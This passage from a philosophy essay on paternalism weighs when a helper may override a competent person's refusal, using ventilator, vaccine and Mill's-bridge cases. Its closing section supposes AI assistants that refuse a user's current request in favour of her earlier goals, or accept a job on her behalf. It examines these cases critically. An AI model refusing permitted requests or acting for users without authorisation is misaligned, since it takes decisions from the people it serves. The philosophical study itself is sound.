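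A deeper problem is that the AI might no longer be consulting the squirrel. To have a view about how to run the world, a squirrel would need language, abstract thought and some idea of what a world is. Moret replies that humans can't work out their own extrapolated volitions either, so the AI has to add abilities in both cases. He also points out that the AI would change only a model of the squirrel, not the squirrel itself, and he agrees with other philosophers that even enhancing a real animal needn't destroy its identity.

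Even if he is right about identity, the enhanced squirrel may be a poor guide to what the squirrel in the tree wants. An adult is the same individual as the child she was, but her opinions about tax policy don't tell us what she wanted when she was four. Ruth at least has views about ageing that the AI might get wrong. The squirrel has no views about most of the questions the AI would use its model to answer, so the answers would come from the model rather than being corrections of views the squirrel already had.

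Moret has stressed elsewhere that his proposal follows what beings would want after extrapolation, not what they want now. But his case against suffering needs little extrapolation. He says that all sentient beings want good experiences and want to be free of bad ones, and that once suffering minds existed, their opposition to suffering would move the AI to help them. An AI could act on those wants by finding out what hurts a squirrel and what it will work to get, as researchers did with the mink and their pool. It wouldn't have to work out what the squirrel would think of the proposal if it could understand it.

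## If the extrapolation is right, does a refusal still count?

If a competent adult tells a helper that she is wrong about what he really wants, his answer is evidence about his deeper wishes and should make her less confident. She may also have to abide by it even if she turns out to be right.

### How much should a refusal change the helper's mind?

Ben-Moshe's intern believes that Mr R deep down wants to live. Suppose that before he says anything about the ventilator, she is 90% sure of this because of the remark he made to his wife two years earlier. Suppose also that an informed patient who deep down wanted to live would still refuse the ventilator 20% of the time, and that one who didn't would refuse it 90% of the time. These numbers are invented. When Mr R refuses, her confidence should fall to

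*(0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.18 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 67%.*

Whether that is enough depends on the stakes. If wrongly overriding him does three times as much harm as rightly overriding him does good, she has to be more than 75% sure, by the same arithmetic as for the pension mandate. She was that sure before he refused, but not afterwards. To stay above 75% after a refusal like this, she would have had to start out more than 93% sure.

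She is wrong about a third of the patients who refuse, even though she is 90% sure. As with CEV, the mistakes are concentrated among the people who object.

The result depends heavily on the 20%. Mr R makes his request within days of the accident, and shock might lead half of the patients who deep down want to live to ask for the same thing. His refusal would then lower the intern's confidence only to 83%, and she could still justify keeping the ventilator on. Suppose he asks again some months later, when the shock has passed and 20% is more realistic. Her confidence then drops to about 53%. (This treats the two requests as independent evidence. If he is only repeating himself, her confidence should fall less the second time.) This gives a statistical reason for Ben-Moshe's advice that doctors should give way once a patient has talked his situation through for a long time. It also gives the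 intern a reason to ask for a delay before anyone disconnects the machine, although if she is wrong, Mr R spends those months on a ventilator he wanted to be rid of.

A refusal is weak evidence when the person would probably have refused even if he wanted the help. A delirious patient may push away any mask or needle. If he would do so 70% of the time whether or not he deep down wants treatment, the helper's confidence that he wants it stays at 90% after he refuses. Deception has a similar effect. Someone whose friends have convinced him that a vaccine contains a tracking chip might refuse it 80% of the time if he would want it on the true facts, and 90% of the time if he wouldn't. His refusal lowers the helper's confidence by only about one percentage point. But she can often show him the evidence and ask again, and his second answer will be better evidence than his first.

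Helpers can abuse this reasoning to dismiss every objection, as Berlin's ruler does. As a precaution, the helper can write down, before she asks, how likely a refusal would be if she were right and how likely if she were wrong. If the two numbers are the same, she has admitted that a refusal wouldn't change her mind, and she should have to explain why.

### When there is no doubt left

Suppose a perfect method of prediction has shown the intern that Mr R would want to live if he were fully informed and had time to reflect. His refusal then gives her no further evidence about his deeper wishes.

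The philosopher Daniel Groll holds that a competent person's will settles the matter, regardless of what would be good for them. When a dinner guest says "no more wine, thank you", she is making a decision, not giving her host information about whether more wine would be good for her. A host who weighs her answer against how much she would enjoy another glass, and then pours, has misunderstood what she was doing. On this view, the intern shouldn't treat Mr R's refusal as one consideration to weigh against others, even a very important one.

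Other philosophers object to overriding him because of what it implies about him. Cholbi describes and defends a family of such views in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (2016). For Seana Shiffrin, a paternalist puts her own judgement in place of the other person's, which intrudes on and insults his agency. Jonathan Quong adds that she acts on a negative judgement of his abilities, and so treats him as an inferior. Neither objection depends on whether her judgement is sound.

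One might doubt that a *true* judgement can be an insult. An accountant doesn't insult a colleague who often makes mistakes by checking his sums. Cholbi answers that respect requires deferring to people even when they reason badly. The accountant example partly supports him, since most people would see a difference between pointing out the wrong figure and secretly replacing it. But some overrides don't seem insulting. The official who seizes the man at Mill's bridge needn't think him any less sensible than other people who haven't heard about the bridge. The intern might likewise think that almost anybody, herself included, would ask to die in a first week like Mr R's.

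Cholbi thinks a large enough benefit may outweigh the objection, and that some interferences are worse than others. He compares a friend who encourages you to be frugal by insisting on no birthday presents with one who disables pop-up advertisements on your computer because they tempt you to spend. The second friend interferes more with how you decide.

In Cholbi's account, people have three rational powers: recognising which ends are worth choosing, selecting among them, and pursuing the ones they select. The more central a power is to who someone is, the worse it is to interfere with it. Ben-Moshe uses this to defend the intern, who leaves Mr R free to think and choose and only stops him from carrying out his choice. The defence is weaker because Mr R is paralysed from the neck down, and asking other people for things is nearly the only way he can act. A hospital that refuses this request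 leaves him very little power to pursue the ends he selects.

### He would have agreed

The intern might say that Mr R *would* consent if he had thought it through. People often accept this kind of excuse. If your housemate borrows your umbrella while you are asleep, she can reasonably say that you would have agreed. But if you told her last night not to take it, she can't excuse herself by saying that you would have changed your mind if you had thought about it more.

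Enoch has argued that hypothetical consent sometimes matters, and his distinction between nonalienation and sovereignty helps to explain when. While you're asleep, you aren't trying to have the last word about your umbrella, so your housemate needs to consider only whether borrowing it fits your values. Surgeons reason the same way about an unconscious accident victim. But Mr R is awake and has answered. If the intern is right about him, keeping him alive fits his deepest commitments, and his hypothetical consent is a good reply to the complaint that the hospital is forcing an alien life on him, but not to the complaint that the decision was his.

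Real consent given in advance is different. Ben-Moshe mentions a proposal by John Davis that when someone's preferences conflict, others should respect any third preference he has about how to resolve the conflict. Suppose Mr R had told his wife, "If I ask to die in the first three months, make them wait." By making him wait, the hospital would then be following his instruction. In fact, he said only what he would want, not who should decide if he later wanted something else.

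Ben-Moshe uses a test that falls somewhere between actual and hypothetical consent. He asks whether the patient could come to recognise the authority of his true or ideal self by deliberating from the values he has now. It doesn't count if only a nonrational conversion or a blow to the head would make him recognise it. A patient who could never do so through deliberation would find his ideal self's values about as foreign as those of the surrounding society, so Ben-Moshe wants doctors to be much more cautious about imposing them.

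The test usefully bars the intern from sedating or misleading Mr R, because either would damage the deliberation she is appealing to. Ben-Moshe also thinks doctors who override patients in this way should have to keep explaining to people who can hold them to account why they believe the patient could come to agree.

But "could" is ambiguous. If Mr R can easily reason his way to wanting to live, the intern should help him do so, and once he agrees there is nothing left to override. If he could reach that conclusion but never does, the test would seem to let the hospital ignore him indefinitely. Ben-Moshe avoids this by telling doctors to concede after long discussion. In practice, then, his test depends on whether the patient is likely to change their mind reasonably soon, and it supports delaying what the patient wants better than it supports refusing it permanently. He adds that the ideal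 self would endorse deferring to it, but people trained by a cult endorse their training in the same way.

### Respecting more than one thing

The disagreement so far is about whether the intern should respect Mr R's refusal or his deeper wish. Grill argues in *Respect for what?* that she owes respect to both, and that disregarding either is regrettable.

He separates choices, which show in behaviour, from preferences, which are a person's overall evaluations of the alternatives. To show that choices matter on their own, he imagines picking one of two hummus wraps that he likes equally. It would be disrespectful to take it out of his hand and give him the other one, even though this wouldn't frustrate any preference or make him worse off. To show that preferences matter on their own, he imagines a guest on a hike who always prefers trendy jackets to windproof ones. She has brought neither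 and assumes her hosts will decide which spare jacket to lend her. They have some reason to lend her the trendy one, although she hasn't chosen anything and will probably be cold.

Grill gives extra weight to what he calls *true* preferences. To find them, he starts from the preferences a person already has that bear on the decision, rather than those of an idealised version of her, who he too fears could be someone quite different. He then removes as few as possible, weakest first, until the rest could all be satisfied together in the world as it is. He judges a preference's strength by what she would sacrifice for it. Oedipus, for example, wants to marry Jocasta and doesn't want to marry his mother. Jocasta is his mother, so one of these preferences has to go, even though he sees no conflict between them.

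The method can justify overriding someone whose strongest wish cannot be satisfied. Grill changes Mill's example so that the man on the bridge believes he can save his family by crossing, and cares about this more than his own life. But his family is beyond help. Since nothing could satisfy his wish to save them, that wish no longer counts, and his wish to survive is a reason to stop him.

The method gives the intern less certainty about Mr R than she might hope. His wish to die could be satisfied on its own, but if he also wants to see his son marry and his grandchild born, he can't have everything he wants. Suppose his wish to die has a strength of 5, and the other two have strengths of 4 and 3. Removing the wish to die loses 5 and removing the others loses 7, so the method removes the wish to die, and his true preferences favour the ventilator. If the wish to die has a strength of 8, they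 favour disconnecting it. He would be giving up the wedding and the birth to die, which suggests that the second case may be closer to the truth.

Calling a wish impossible can also bring in the helper's own beliefs. Grill says that many Jehovah's Witnesses expect to live forever in a paradise on Earth. Because he thinks this won't happen, he sets that preference aside and suggests that the wish to recover may then outweigh the wish to avoid a blood transfusion. He concludes that there is some reason to give the blood even against the patient's choice. Ben-Moshe's clear example of *external* paternalism was a doctor who thinks a Witness's religion is mistaken. Grill treats much the same judgement as part of respecting what the patient truly prefers. Someone who shares his view of the religion may find this acceptable, but the Witness would have good reason to say that the doctor had overruled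 her faith.

Grill doubts that there is any principled way to balance these kinds of respect. Still, his view shows how a refusal can count both as evidence and in its own right. In the earlier example, a right override gained 1 unit and a wrong one lost 3. Suppose that overriding a refusal also costs *r* units, whether or not the helper is right. She then needs a confidence *p* such that

*p > (3 + r) ÷ 4.*

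If *r* is 0, the threshold is still 75%. If *r* is 0.5, she has to be more than 87.5% sure. If *r* is 1 or more, no amount of certainty is enough, because disregarding the refusal does at least as much harm as a correct override does good. Someone who agrees with Groll would reject the formula, since it treats disregarding the refusal as a harm that a large enough benefit can outweigh.

### The person he will become

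The best case for overriding a refusal may be that the person's future self also has a say. Suppose a sprinter of twenty-two takes a drug that will ruin his joints by the time he is forty-five. He knows this and thinks a few medals are worth it. If he will later see this view of life as foolish, a coach who stops him can say that he will want healthy joints when he has to live with the damage. She doesn't have to claim that he secretly wants them now.

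This weakens some familiar objections to paternalism. The sprinter knows his present values better than anyone else does, but he doesn't have the same advantage in knowing what he will value in middle age. The coach, who has met a lot of retired sprinters, may be better at predicting that. Leaving him alone also doesn't simply let him run his own life, because his younger self would be using up his older self's chance to do so. But a predicted change of values shouldn't always override what he wants now. The coach might be wrong about how he will change, and if the older man will be just as much a product of his circumstances as the younger one, it isn't obvious why the older man's values should take priority.

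Wilkinson (2023), in *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism*, bases a more radical version of the argument on the philosopher Derek Parfit's view of personal identity. Parfit held that a person's continued existence consists in physical and psychological connections, such as memories, values and character traits, which can be stronger or weaker. Someone's connections to himself in forty years may be so weak that his future self is, in the ways that matter, like another person. Mill allowed interference to prevent harm to others, so he might also have to allow it to prevent harm to such a future self.

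*Can identity-relative paternalism shift the focus from the principle of autonomy?* (2023), a commentary on Wilkinson's proposal, observes that defenders of paternalism usually either deny that autonomy always comes first or question whether a decision was really autonomous. Wilkinson can accept that a decision was fully autonomous and still say that it harms somebody who didn't make it.

He illustrates this with three people who have the capacity to decide:

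- James, who is in his late fifties and in poor health, refuses a COVID-19 vaccine because he thinks it contains a microchip.
- Jenny plans to give birth at home without medical help, far from a hospital, although her baby is lying sideways.
- John, in his twenties, let the roll of a dice decide that doctors shouldn't resuscitate him if his heart stopped. He gave up the dice long ago but never revised the directive, and at fifty he collapses at a party.

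Nobody would let James's mother refuse the vaccine for a son with an intellectual disability because *she* believed it contained a microchip, or let John's husband roll a dice to decide what happens to John at the party. Wilkinson asks why John's younger self should have more power over him as he lies on the floor than his husband does.

Wilkinson's answer is *identity-relative paternalism*. When a person is only weakly connected to his future self, others should stop him from doing to that self what they would be justified in stopping him from doing to someone else. This applies most clearly to John, whose directive is decades old. Wilkinson suggests that directives could lose their binding force after a certain time unless the patient reviews them. The view applies less clearly to Jenny, whom motherhood or the death of her baby might change profoundly within days. Her case is also an awkward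 test of a view about harming oneself, because the baby is at risk too. The view doesn't apply to James, who will be much the same person if he catches the virus next month.

Comparing a future self to another person also limits what anyone may do to protect that future self. Wilkinson imagines that Cain could save his brother Abel by donating part of his liver but declines. Doctors wouldn't cut Cain open to save Abel, so they shouldn't force a caesarean on Jenny to protect her future self either.

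Surprisingly, Wilkinson's argument doesn't give the intern a reason to keep Mr R on the ventilator. A reckless choice that leaves someone alive but badly injured may harm his distant future self, but if the choice kills him, that future self never exists. Wilkinson accepts that his view may therefore be more permissive about choices that kill than about choices that maim, and that it wouldn't support a ban on assisted suicide. A contented Mr R ten years from now would benefit if the hospital overrode his refusal, but disconnecting the ventilator wouldn't harm that man, because he would never exist.

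Someone who believes that a person remains the same person throughout his life can reject this approach. Accepting it makes overriding harder to describe as help. If the older sprinter is like another person, the coach is restricting one man to benefit another, which may be justified, but she can no longer tell the younger man that she is doing it for him.

### Assistants that push back

The same questions arise with AI systems that many people use every day. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue in *Positive Alignment* that AI should actively help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. They point out that users may prefer flattery to the truth, or quick answers to understanding, so a system trained only to satisfy preferences can serve people badly.

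Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that AI models could learn when to disagree, defer or step back. A model with a long memory could give more weight to a user's considered projects than to her impulsive requests, and could sometimes resist a short-term preference that conflicts with her stated long-term goals. This standard is much more modest than CEV's, because the system relies on what the user has said and doesn't have to work out what a wiser version of her would say. They also don't assume that people's ideas of flourishing would converge if someone extrapolated them.

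They recognise the danger of paternalism and distinguish *consented guidance*, in which a user authorises the system to help her act on her higher-order goals, from *technocratic imposition*, in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. They compare a good assistant to a doctor or lawyer, who may know better but leaves the final choice to the client. They also want people to be free to choose a system that simply follows instructions.

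Authorisation is a good answer to many worries about hypothetical consent, but people can change their minds after giving it. Suppose Priya tells her assistant in January that finishing her thesis matters most to her, and asks it to keep her from distractions. In March she asks it to plan a two-week holiday. The assistant reminds her of the thesis, and she tells it to go ahead. She may be giving in to an impulse, or she may have decided that the thesis matters less than she thought. If the assistant refuses, it will be enforcing what she wanted in January against what she wants in March, and only the Priya of March can now object. If she is grateful in June, that won't prove the refusal was right, just as Ana's gratitude didn't prove it in her case.

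The harm here is small, because Priya can book the holiday herself or use another assistant. It would be greater if the assistant controlled her bank account, or if every available assistant made the same judgement about what was good for her. Laukkonen and colleagues describe developers' detailed specifications for a model's behaviour as a kind of contract between developers, users and regulators, which can include ways of resolving conflicts. A specification could require the assistant to follow the user's latest clear instruction once she has heard the reminder. Yudkowsky gives Fred's friends roughly the same rule. The specification could also let her choose a stricter rule in advance, but it would then need to include a way for her to cancel it.

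Better models of what people value wouldn't remove the need for such rules. *Full-Stack Alignment*, a 2025 proposal by Edelman and colleagues, calls for "thick" models of value that include people's practices and roles and the norms of their institutions, according to Laukkonen and colleagues. Its supporters also want AI models, organisations and wider social systems to be aligned together. An assistant with a richer model might understand that Priya's holiday is a visit to her dying grandmother, and that her duties as a granddaughter matter more to her than a deadline. It would make fewer mistakes and so have fewer reasons to resist her, but it would still need a rule about whether it may act against her when it disagrees.

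Acting on a prediction about Priya can deprive her of something she cares about, even if the prediction is correct and she would welcome it. Suppose the assistant knows which of three jobs she would accept after a month of thinking, and accepts it for her that afternoon. She gets the job she would have chosen without having chosen it. In Cholbi's terms, the assistant has cut the usual link between her judgement and what happens in her life. If she had asked it to decide, this would be ordinary delegation. Otherwise she misses the month in which she might have learned what she wanted from her work, and she may find it harder to stand by the decision if the job goes badly. Laukkonen and colleagues would judge an assistant partly by whether users become better at doing things without it, and an assistant that made Priya's decisions for her could do badly by that measure even if every decision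 was right.
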